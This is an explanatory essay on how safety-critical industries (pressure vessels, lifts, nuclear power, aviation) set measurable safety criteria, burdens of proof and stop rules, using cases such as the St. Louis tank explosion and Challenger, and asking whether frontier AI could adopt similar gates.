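# How safety-critical industries set measurable safety criteria for permission to operate, and whether AI development could do the same

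## What a safety gate consists of

In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, a failure can kill people, sometimes many at once, and sometimes people who had no say in running the system. Governments therefore require someone to show that such a system meets stated criteria before it starts operating, and often to keep showing it for as long as the system runs. A safety gate is a point at which a system may not start, continue or expand until someone has shown this. Passenger lifts and steam boilers pass through safety gates too. Researchers and governments now ask whether the same arrangement could work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The terms for discussing that question come from the older industries, and a hot water tank can serve as an example to explain most of them.

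### Hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

A factory that runs on steam may keep water in a closed steel tank at 330°F. Water in an open pan would boil away at that temperature, but in the tank a pressure of about 100 pounds per square inch keeps it liquid. If the tank wall fails, the pressure drops and part of the water instantly turns to steam. This happened at a box factory in St. Louis, Missouri, in 2017. The tank held about 510 gallons, and the escaping steam expanded by about 75 times the tank's volume, according to the *Factual Investigative Update* from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate.

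A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, or "a potential source of harm" in the risk lexicon of Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). The tank's hazard is its stored energy. Severity is how bad the harm would be, which depends on the injury and on how many people it reaches. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs over a stated period, usually a year. Risk combines likelihood with severity. Different remedies act on different terms. A thicker wall lowers only the likelihood of a rupture, while moving the workbench to the other end of the building lowers only the severity. Running the system at a lower pressure reduces the hazard itself, because the tank then stores less energy.

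Plants with hundreds of risks to compare usually work in round numbers. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes the method. Engineers round each likelihood to a power of ten, sort injuries into bins such as first aid, hospitalisation, long-term disability and death, and plot the results on a grid called a risk matrix. The essay's examples include a valve scalding a worker with steam (1 in 10 a year) and a heat exchanger bursting and maiming someone (1 in 1,000 a year). These are real types of accident, but the probabilities are invented. The grid lets engineers compare the two, but somebody still has to decide whether either risk is tolerable, meaning that a society or regulator accepts it in return for a benefit.

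### The five parts

Any safety gate has five parts:

- the target: how safe the system has to be
- the measure: what somebody observes or calculates in order to compare the system with the target
- the evidence: what counts as showing that the system passes
- the decider: who rules on the evidence
- the stop rule: what follows if the system fails the criterion, or if the evidence never arrives

In Britain, *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* (2000) contain all five in a few pages. They apply to pressurised equipment at work, such as steam boilers and compressed-air tanks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, asked industry in its *Pressure Safety Systems Regulations (PSSR) Call for Evidence (CfE)* (2025) whether the regulations still made sense, and reported in September 2026 that it had identified no case for changing the law.

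The target is qualitative. The system must "not cause danger when properly used" between one examination and the next, assuming normal maintenance. The measure is the actual condition of every part whose failure could hurt someone, such as the vessel wall, and of protective devices, such as relief valves. Before running the system, the user must also establish its safe operating limits, including a margin of safety.

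For evidence, the user needs a written scheme that lists the parts to be examined and sets the method and interval. The examiner must deliver a report within 28 days of each examination, stating which parts he examined and their condition. The examiner, whom the Regulations call the "competent person", is also the decider. He need not be a government official and may work for the company. If he does, he should be independent of the people who operate the equipment and have enough authority to stop its use, according to HSE's guide for users, *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)*.

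The stop rule relies mainly on a deadline. Every report must name the date after which the system may not run without a further examination. If no examination has taken place by then, the user must shut the system down, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The examiner can also set a deadline for repairs, and the user must shut the system down if it is missed. If the examiner thinks the danger is imminent, he reports in writing at once, the system stays off until the repairs are done, and the enforcing authority is told within 14 days. The examiner and user may agree in writing to postpone an examination once, but only if the delay creates no danger and the user tells the authority before the original date.

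Lifts are examined under a similar system, but at shorter intervals. HSE's *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2019) gives a default interval of six months for a lift that ever carries people and twelve months for one that carries only loads. A lift also needs a new examination after damage, a long time out of use or a substantial change, because any of these can make the last report out of date before the next examination is due.

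A gate also needs a scope, which determines what it applies to. The British examination rules cover steam at any pressure, but they cover other gases and liquids only if at least one vessel reaches 250 "bar litres" (its pressure in bar multiplied by its volume in litres). Pressure times volume is a quantity of energy, and 250 bar litres is 25 kilojoules, so the threshold is based on a crude measure of the hazard. The rules exempt equipment that is the subject of a research experiment.

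City rules required a safety gate for the St. Louis tank, but CSB's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) shows that parts of it were missing. The city's code had a strict stop rule that prohibited anyone from operating a pressure vessel the city had not inspected and approved, and it let officials seal unsafe equipment. The manufacturer's form also gave a measurable limit, a minimum thickness of 0.2204 inches for the tank's bottom, but the CSB found no sign that Loy-Lange had any programme for measuring the wall. For evidence, the code required a yearly inspection "as thorough as circumstances permit" and named no method. The inspectors responsible for approval came from an understaffed city office. They visited the company's steam system four times in the tank's 20 years and had no record of the tank, because Loy-Lange had never registered it.

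When the tank's bottom tore open on April 3, 2017, its thinnest point measured 0.012 inches, about a twentieth of the required thickness. The explosion killed a worker and threw the tank through the roof of a business some 520 feet away, where it killed three more people. The CSB attributed the explosion to the company's failure to control corrosion and a bad repair in 2012, and listed the city's missed inspections as a contributing factor. St. Louis has since strengthened its rules with an ordinance, in force since November 2025, that requires inspectors who hold a national commission to examine every such vessel each year under a national code, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2026).

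### Criteria on outcomes, on design and on process

"Must not cause danger" is hard to check as it stands, so regulators and operators turn such targets into something narrower.

An outcome criterion limits the harm itself, for instance in deaths per year. The MIRI essay gives two rough figures. A well-run American refinery routinely accepts about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any single source of risk will kill one person. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. Criteria like these address what people care about and allow comparison between very different activities. But engineers can't measure a new machine's death rate directly, so they have to calculate it, and the calculation can be badly wrong. The same essay puts the real failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1 in 100.

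A design criterion constrains how a system is designed. A common one is that no single failure may be catastrophic. A reviewer can check this from drawings, before anyone is at risk and without knowing any probabilities, but the check can't be used to estimate how often two parts might fail together. The Space Shuttle did not meet this criterion. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets, and from December 1982 NASA classed them as "Criticality 1", its term for a part without back-up whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. A strict no-single-failure rule would have grounded the Shuttle until the joint was redesigned. NASA did not treat the classification as a reason to stop flying, and in January 1986 a joint failed and the crew of the Challenger died.

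A process criterion requires someone to carry out a step, such as a review or an inspection. It is the easiest kind of criterion to verify, because a verifier only has to check for a signature, and the easiest to satisfy without improving safety. Before each Shuttle launch, contractors certified their components in writing and successive levels of NASA management endorsed the certificates. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed these steps for Challenger "in a procedural sense", but the paperwork, several inches thick, contained no mention of the O-ring problem.

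The Commission also found that the booster project manager had imposed a constraint on further launches after an O-ring showed erosion in 1985, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know that the constraint existed. This case shows the value of the stricter British boiler rules, which allow only one postponement and require the user to report it to an outside authority.

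Most gates mix these criteria. The pressure regulations rely on process criteria (a scheme exists, an examination took place) and design criteria (operating limits, protective devices), but contain no figure for deaths or explosions.

### What the permission attaches to

People often use "certified", "licensed" and "approved" as if they meant the same thing. In safety regulation they attach to different objects.

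Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body acting for it, that a design meets the applicable rules. Aviation authorities certify each type of airliner in this way. They judge the drawings, the tests and the analysis behind them, so certification cannot detect corrosion that sets in later.

A licence to operate is granted to an organisation, often for a particular place. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses a named company for an identified nuclear site once it is satisfied that the company is capable of the work. ONR "does not license the design", according to its *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024), but it offers a separate, voluntary assessment of reactor designs. A company must hold a licence before it installs or operates a reactor, but the licence alone does not authorise every later step. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations*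 (2026), the company needs a further safety report to justify starting construction that bears on nuclear safety, typically the first structural concrete, and may also need ONR's specific permission. ONR can also set hold points, where an activity may not continue until ONR formally consents.

Approval for sale covers a product, such as a medicine, usually for a stated use. The authority will never meet most of the buyers, so it has to base its decision far more on the product and its instructions than on the competence of its users.

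The same equipment can be subject to more than one of these regimes. A new passenger lift must meet product rules on design, construction and installation when it first comes into use, as HSE's *Passenger lifts and escalators* sets out. If the lift is in a workplace, it must still have the periodic examinations afterwards.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines whether a system may run when nobody knows if it is safe. The system stays off if the operator must show that it is safe, but keeps running if the regulator must show that it is dangerous.

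Established industries mostly make the operator responsible for demonstrating safety. HSE's *Written schemes of examination* (2012) says that users of pressure systems must demonstrate that the systems are safe within their operating limits. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found the same pattern in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, where developers and providers have to demonstrate that their products are suitably safe and outside bodies inspect them repeatedly. In some industries the operator does this with a safety case, a structured written argument backed by evidence. The operator has to produce the required evidence, which is measured against the gate's target, but does not have to prove that nothing can go wrong, since no one could.

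This arrangement shuts down sound equipment whenever an examiner is late, which is presumably why the British rules allow that single postponement. It is rarely the only safeguard. The examiner can also stop a boiler in imminent danger, but only after forming the opinion that it is dangerous. The St. Louis code likewise combined a ban on uninspected vessels, which put the burden on the owner, with a power for officials to seal equipment they judged unsafe. Once the company had left its tank off the register, only the power to seal was of any practical use, and that depended on an inspector happening to notice the tank.

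Loy-Lange's lawyer later told investigators that "no one ever told Loy-Lange that it was unsafe" to operate a leaking pressure vessel. In fact, the company's maintenance contractor had recommended at least three times in 2004 that it have the tank inspected. The lawyer's remark also assumes that the company could run the tank until somebody objected, but the city's code had required approval first.

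The same question came up on the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, and the forecast for the morning was about 26°F. One of them, Robert Ebeling, recalled that "we were way below our data base". The company's managers overruled the engineers and NASA launched. The lack of data at 26°F was reason enough not to launch if the people who wanted to launch had to show it was safe, but not if the people who objected had to show it was unsafe.

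## How regulators decide how much risk is tolerable

Britain's boiler rules set a target in words ("not cause danger") and leave the examiner to judge whether a vessel meets it. Nuclear regulators in several countries have put a number on the chance of death that a power station may impose on its neighbours. That number expresses how much risk people should have to live with in return for electricity, so no experiment could settle what it should be. Regulators have mostly chosen it by comparing the plant's risk with risks that people already run, or with the cost of making the plant safer.

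### The American safety goals

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the term. For two decades regulators applied it without calculating how likely an accident was. They imagined a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required safeguards against them. There was no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to explain better what level of safety it was aiming for. The NRC published its final safety goal policy in August 1986, after several drafts and a two-year trial. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) is a detailed history of the process.

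The 1986 policy statement sets two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that their risk to society should be about the same as, or lower than, the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

To give "significant" a value, the Commission added two quantitative health objectives, which limit risks relative to those Americans already faced. The first covers prompt death, meaning death soon after an accident from a very high dose of radiation. For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, this risk should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other kinds of accident. The second covers fatal cancer among people living within ten miles and limits that risk to 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other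 causes.

In round figures, 5 Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 die of cancer. A thousandth of each gives the yearly caps:

- prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million
- cancer death: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), an overview of national practice, also lists these as the usual values. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 200 of them will die of cancer in an ordinary year, and the objective allows the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year on average. That average could come from a very long run of years with no deaths and one very bad accident.

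The distances affect how strict the caps are. In the 1983 trial version, the NRC averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Including distant residents, who face little risk, made the figure lower than the risk to people close by. In practice, the cap on prompt deaths is usually stricter than the cap on cancer deaths. Travers, who then headed the NRC's staff, explained in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that a plant that meets the first cap will generally have a cancer risk far below the second.

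### Why they are goals and not limits

A plant can miss these goals and keep its licence. The licence depends on adequate protection, which the NRC judges case by case and presumes to exist when a plant complies with NRC regulations. The Commission uses the safety goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. In 1989 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, described the test as whether the plants built and run under the rules, taken together, cause no more risk than the goals allow. In 1990 the Commission declined to turn the numbers into licensing requirements because the calculations behind them were too uncertain. Staff may consider a plant's result in a licensing decision but can't base the decision on it alone.

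Travers proposed adding the sentence "The safety goals are not limits, but goals" to the policy. The Commission had asked for this point to be included, but it never issued his revision. His draft also described using the goals as guidance on "how far to go when proposing safety enhancements".

That use comes from the NRC's "backfit rule", which governs new demands on existing plants. The rule took its present form after the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, sued the NRC and won a ruling in 1987. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule's two tiers. If a plant needs a change to provide adequate protection, the NRC must require it and may not consider the cost. If the plant is already adequately safe, the NRC must show that the change would improve safety substantially and be worth the money. After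 the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the NRC ordered emergency mitigation measures because they were needed for adequate protection, and stronger containment vents because the safety gain was substantial and worth the money.

The safety goals help to decide what counts as a substantial safety gain. Before a full cost-benefit analysis, the regulator's staff check how far a proposal would lower the core damage frequency (the estimated yearly frequency of severe damage to a reactor's fuel), and they normally drop the proposal if the gain is too small. The goals therefore restrain the regulator more directly than any plant. They supply a target and a measure, which are two of the five parts of a safety gate, but they don't supply a stop rule.

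### The British scheme

Britain uses two numbers for each kind of risk and places a legal duty on the operator. The upper number, the "basic safety level", is the limit of what is tolerable. The lower number, the "basic safety objective", is broadly acceptable. For the risk that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a given person off the site, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million a year.

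Sources differ on how firm the upper number is. Zheng and colleagues describe it as absolute, so that above it operations must cease or the regulator must refuse the licence, whatever the cost. Gordon and colleagues describe both numbers as targets that inform the decisions of Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, and write only that new facilities "should meet at least" the upper one. Their account is probably the better guide because the lead author works for ONR, and it leaves some room for judgement about old plants.

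Between the two numbers, the operator must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adopting every available improvement unless the money, time or effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As an invented example, suppose a filter would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 1,000 neighbours over 40 years, preventing 0.4 deaths on average. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £800,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter if it cost £1 million. The British test would require it, because £1 million is not grossly more than £800,000.

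The duty still applies when risk is below the lower number, so an operator can't refuse an improvement just because the plant has met its target. But ONR generally won't spend its own resources pressing for further improvements then.

The American goals are not necessarily stricter than Britain's, even though 5 in 10 million is half of Britain's lower figure and a 200th of its upper one. The two schemes count deaths differently and put the burden of proof on different parties. A British operator must show that the next improvement is not worth making, whereas in the United States, once a plant provides adequate protection, the NRC must show that the improvement is worth making. Two plants with the same calculated risk could therefore face quite different demands.

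### Many deaths at once

All the figures so far measure individual risk, the yearly chance that an activity will kill a particular person, or an average person in a particular place. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that harm many people at once. Regulators usually express it as the yearly frequency of accidents that kill a stated number of people. Two imaginary plants show why measuring individual risk can fail to reveal societal risk.

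| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths in one accident | 1 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of accidents | once in 100 years | once in a million years |
| Average deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Yearly risk to each neighbour | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

These plants score the same on individual risk and on average deaths. Even if every death counts the same, the plants differ in losses that average deaths don't include. An accident at plant B would also destroy a town, overwhelm every hospital in the region and leave few people to rebuild.

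Regulators who accept this argument still have to choose how much extra weight to give large accidents. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Used as an exponent, it makes a tenfold rise in deaths count as about a sixteenfold rise in harm. The Dutch rule gives large accidents far more weight. According to Gordon and colleagues, the Netherlands limits the frequency of an accident that kills *n* people, where *n* is more than 10, to 10⁻³/*n*² per year. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold.

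Plant B would just meet the Dutch limit on individual risk, which is 1 in a million a year. The Dutch group rule allows an accident that kills 10,000 people at most once in 100 billion years, so plant B would fail it by a factor of 100,000. It is hard to see how any operator could produce evidence for a frequency that low. For an accident that kills 100 people, the Dutch limit is 1 in 10 million a year. Britain's lower figure for an accident of that size is the same, and its upper figure is 1 in 100,000 a year.

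The NRC has no such number. It dropped the advisory committee's weighting. Although its second qualitative goal is about society, its cancer objective limits the average risk to people nearby, so the cap is the same whether a plant has 100 neighbours or 100,000. The committee pointed out in 1985 that this made it an individual risk goal, because it did not depend on how many people an accident affected.

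The NRC also has no goal for limiting land contamination. Its staff raised the idea in 1997 and 2000 but thought the methods for predicting contamination were too weak to support a numerical goal. After Fukushima, the Commission considered a separate policy on property damage but decided to update its cost-benefit guidance instead. Zheng and colleagues argue that Fukushima showed what a health-based goal omits, because the accident caused limited direct harm from radiation but contaminated a large area and displaced its residents for years.

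### Objections to the numbers

A new risk is not necessarily acceptable because it is small compared with the background rate, which may itself be far too high. The background rate also varies from place to place. South Korea applies the same 0.1% rule as the United States, but its cap on cancer deaths is 1 in a million a year, half the American figure, which implies that it started from a lower background rate. The rule therefore holds reactors to a stricter limit in healthier countries. It also applies to each industry separately, so a thousand industries that each added 0.1% would together double the risk.

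The 0.1% figure was one of several proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, suggested capping individual risk at 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed 1 in 10,000 as an upper bound and 1 in 100 million as a design target. The advisory committee compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution was thought to kill 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It set nuclear power's upper limit at the bottom of that range.

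The Commission chose a ratio it considered low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. That is a reasonable defence of a benchmark for judging regulations, but a weaker defence of a pass mark, because a plant just above the limit would have to close while one just below it could run.

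Another objection is that people living beside a reactor may not have consented to its risk, whereas many of the people in the background accident figures chose to drive or swim. Some neighbours may have lived there before the reactor was built. The NRC's policy language compares nuclear risk with driving, swimming and flying, and refers to people who accept a risk "or are part of a society that accepts risk". The comparison relies mostly on the second half of that phrase, since a neighbour can object to the plant and still belong to a society that wants it. The best reply is probably that the alternatives also impose risks without consent, as coal smoke does, and that the nuclear cap is a thousandth of the background risk. But this reply justifies the total risk better than its distribution. The final objective protects an average person within a mile, rather than the most exposed individual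 as in the advisory committee's 1980 draft, so some neighbours may bear more risk than the cap.

The objection that has most influenced regulators is that a single number hides how uncertain the risk estimate is. Travers distinguished three sources of uncertainty: engineers may have the wrong failure rate for a part such as a pump, they may have the wrong model, for instance of how operators behave in an emergency, or they may have left something out altogether. Error bars don't account for accidents that nobody thought of. The NRC excluded sabotage from its goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

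He answered that calculation reveals these uncertainties rather than creating them. Fukushima gives this some support, because Japan had relied on fixed design rules that did not account for an extreme tsunami, and had been reluctant to use risk calculations in regulation. The NRC also requires safety margins and independent layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on the calculation alone. The number is still not reliable enough to decide a case by itself, which is why the Commission calls it a goal. The risk thresholds now proposed for AI have the same problem.

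### Japan's debate over a national goal

Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima and has since introduced much stricter rules, but is still discussing whether to adopt formal national safety goals. Its regulator already has working figures of at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and at most one release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived contaminant, per million reactor-years. The second figure addresses the loss of land and homes, which the American goals omit.

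Zheng and colleagues object to making the first figure a national goal. Japanese utilities already estimate their core damage frequencies at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year, so they would meet the goal at once and have no reason to improve. The researchers fear a return of the "safety myth", the belief before 2011 that a plant that complied with the rules was safe. They also oppose a stricter number, arguing that if every plant had to show 1 in a million, its engineers would be tempted, perhaps unconsciously, to adjust their assumptions until the result met the target. There is already some reason for caution about the utilities' estimates. They put the risk from particular hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis at between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion a year, although a tsunami led to three meltdowns in Japan in 2011.

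Under the proposed alternative, the regulator would set health objectives as an absolute upper limit on risk. Each utility would then propose a risk target for its own plant, strictly below the plant's current estimated risk, and commit to physical improvements to reach it. A review every ten years would reset the target.

This would keep up the pressure to improve, but a utility whose target depends on its own risk estimate gains by starting with a pessimistic one, which it can later lower without reducing the actual risk. The requirement for physical improvements offers some protection, but someone would still have to check the calculations. Zheng and colleagues report that Japan's regulator mostly offers general comments on them and does not verify them independently.

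### American reform since May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance (NRC, 2026). The agency has since proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC announcement that the overhaul would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

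In July 2026, Gordon and colleagues still listed the 1986 goals as the American criteria. They also reported that the NRC had adopted a new licensing approach that uses calculated risks to the public and is open to any reactor technology. This may give health objectives more influence over new designs than they had over old ones.

The clearest change to a criterion is a proposed change to the rules on radiation exposure. Existing rules set dose limits and also require licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below them, a duty similar to the British one. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing that duty with a graded approach and raising the dose limits for effluents, the radioactive material that plants release in normal operation (*A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, Nuclear News, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the proposal potentially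 the most significant revision of these standards since 1991. The NRC took comments until August 31.

Nieh defended the proposal by saying that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged", apparently meaning the basic limits and not those for effluents. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at UCS, replied in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that workers and the public could receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". Both statements can be true, because actual doses can rise towards an unchanged limit if the duty to do better than the limit is removed.

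Whether dropping the duty matters depends on whether small doses do harm. The NRC decided to keep its scientific model, which assumes that even a small dose carries some risk of cancer, although the executive order had criticised it (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). Under that model, any dose a plant could have avoided adds some risk, so dropping the duty amounts to a judgement that the added risk is too small to be worth regulating. The NRC expects that existing licensees already comply with the new rule and would let them keep their current programmes, so the effect on doses would depend on how many licensees choose to relax those programmes.

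## How a safety target becomes a design requirement

To turn a cap on deaths per year into a reliability requirement for a pump, someone has to work out which failures could kill people and how often each can be allowed to happen. Aviation regulators started from an accident rate they were willing to accept and divided it among the possible failures. Nuclear engineers mostly work in the other direction, adding up the risk from every accident they can think of and comparing the total with a benchmark.

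### The one-in-a-billion figure

Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure goes back to the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s, according to an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In this circular, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, advises manufacturers how to comply with the main rule on aircraft systems.

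British regulators derived the figure from rough estimates:

- Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
- About 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so systems should cause at most one severe accident in 10 million hours.
- An airliner had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. (A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and its occupants of one or more failures.) An equal share for each is one in a billion.

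Regulators gave each failure condition a fixed share of the total because they found the total impractical to check. The Concorde standard had capped the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions at 1 in 10 million per hour, and a manufacturer could check that only by analysing every hazard and adding up the results. With a fixed share, the engineers working on the brakes can check their own system without waiting for figures from the autopilot engineers.

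The drawback is that the fixed share no longer limits the total risk. If an airliner had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the total would be three times what the regulators intended. Even 100 could be too many for a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 60,000 hours, a single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in the fleet's 60 million hours, so it would probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause six accidents. These figures overstate the danger if most failure conditions in a real design fall well below the limit.

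The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982 and says it has kept them because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. That record is evidence for the whole method, including the design rules that accompany the figures, but it can't show that one in a billion was the right figure. The FAA also says the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

### Matching probability to severity

The same circular sets a looser limit for less serious failure conditions.

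| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
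| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious injuries or deaths | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The permitted probability of a failure condition falls a hundredfold with each step in severity from minor to catastrophic. These numbers are guidance. The legally binding rule uses only verbal terms, which describe what a fleet should experience. A "remote" failure condition may occur several times across a number of aircraft. An "extremely improbable" one should never occur on any aircraft of the type during its operating life. The guidance qualifies its numbers with "about", which allows some latitude. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the stated figure because data on component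 failures are seldom precise.

To apply the table, a manufacturer lists what the aircraft has to do, such as braking or displaying airspeed, and asks what would happen if each function were lost or worked wrongly. Engineers also have to consider functions together, since several minor failures at once can be catastrophic. The severity of the effect sets the target, which engineers use to work out how reliable each part must be. Warnings get targets too. If a fault is catastrophic only when the pilots don't know about it, the combination of the fault and a failed warning light must be extremely improbable.

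Severity also determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. For a major failure condition, the service record of a similar system may be enough, whereas a catastrophic one normally requires a detailed quantitative analysis. An engineer who puts a failure condition in too low a class therefore sets too weak a target and does too little work to check that the system meets it.

The calculation is weakest in how it treats pilots' errors, because the FAA does not think anyone can usefully put a probability on them. If a warning is recognisable and the workload is reasonable, analysts are allowed to assume that the crew responds correctly. In its 2024 circular, the FAA asks for clearer documentation of pilots' response times, which Congress demanded after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

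### How redundancy works, and how it fails

Very few parts are reliable enough on their own to meet a limit of one in a billion, so engineers use redundancy: more than one independent way of doing the same job. They calculate the benefit with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the bad outcome and works back to its causes. They add the probabilities when any one of several causes would be enough (a good approximation when these are small), and multiply them when several things must all go wrong.

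A hypothetical airliner has three hydraulic systems, any one of which can move the control surfaces. In each hour of flight, each system has an 8 in 100,000 chance of pump failure and a 2 in 100,000 chance of losing its fluid through a leak. Either failure disables the system.

- one system fails: 8 in 100,000 + 2 in 100,000 = 1 in 10,000
- all three fail: 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a trillion

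Three fairly ordinary systems together beat the limit by a factor of a thousand. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that the pipes of all three systems pass close to the same wheel, and that the chance of a bursting tyre cutting all of them is 1 in 10 million per hour. This is a second way to reach the bad outcome, so the engineer must add it:

- total: 1 in 10 million + 1 in a trillion ≈ 1 in 10 million

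The calculated probability of failure is now 100,000 times higher than before and a hundred times the limit. Moving one set of pipes to the other side of the aircraft would reduce it noticeably, but adding a fourth hydraulic system would not if its pipes ran past the same wheel.

An event or flaw that disables several supposedly independent safeguards is a common-cause failure. In 1989, a fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the damage drained all three hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the thrust of the remaining two engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. The FAA covers bursting engines in a separate rule, but the accident shows that multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards understates the risk when one event can disable them all.

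Common causes can be ordinary. The circular's examples include leaking fluids, a shared power supply and maintenance errors, such as a mechanic fitting the same seal wrongly in all three systems. It describes three ways to search for common causes. Engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They study outside events such as bird strikes, lightning and tyre bursts. They also look for shared errors in design, manufacture and maintenance. If nobody thinks of a cause, the fault tree will omit it and the calculated probability of failure will be far too low.

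### The ban on catastrophic single failures

The FAA's rule requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that it not result from any single failure. Designers therefore have to assume that any single part may fail on any flight. Even if engineers calculated that a part would fail once in 100 billion hours, it could not be the only thing preventing a crash.

Here, a "single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent. The three hydraulic systems whose pipes run past one wheel would therefore violate the ban as well as the numerical limit.

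A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude simply would not occur. The manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for this exception. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous version of the circular, says that a clean service record, however extensive, "can never be enough" either.

One reason for the ban is that nobody has enough operating experience to confirm that a single part fails only once in a billion hours. With two independent parts, each can fail about once in 30,000 hours, and the chance of both failing during a one-hour flight is still about one in a billion. Airlines can confirm a rate of once in 30,000 hours from experience. The second part also gives some protection against kinds of failure that the designers of the first did not foresee.

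### Hidden failures

Redundancy also depends on the back-up working when the flight begins. A latent failure is one that nobody detects when it happens, such as a seized standby pump. The aircraft flies normally, but one more failure could destroy it.

The one-in-a-billion limit can still leave an individual aircraft at high risk. If a main part fails once in 1,000 hours, and its back-up has a 1 in a million chance of having already failed without anyone noticing, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, which looks acceptable. But an aircraft whose back-up has already failed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in every hour of flight.

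The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a change to the regulations, addresses this problem. It applies where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that it would be impractical to design the problem out, for example by adding a monitor that reveals the fault. It must then meet two further limits, which the circular expresses in numbers:

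- If the hidden failure has already happened, the chance of the failure that would complete the accident must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

Engineers estimate the chance that a backup part has already failed unnoticed by multiplying its failure rate by the time between checks. A standby pump that fails once in a million hours must be checked at least every 1,000 hours to keep that chance within 1 in 1,000. The overall limit of one combined failure in a billion hours still applies, so if the pump's chance is 1 in 1,000, the main part may fail no more than once in a million hours.

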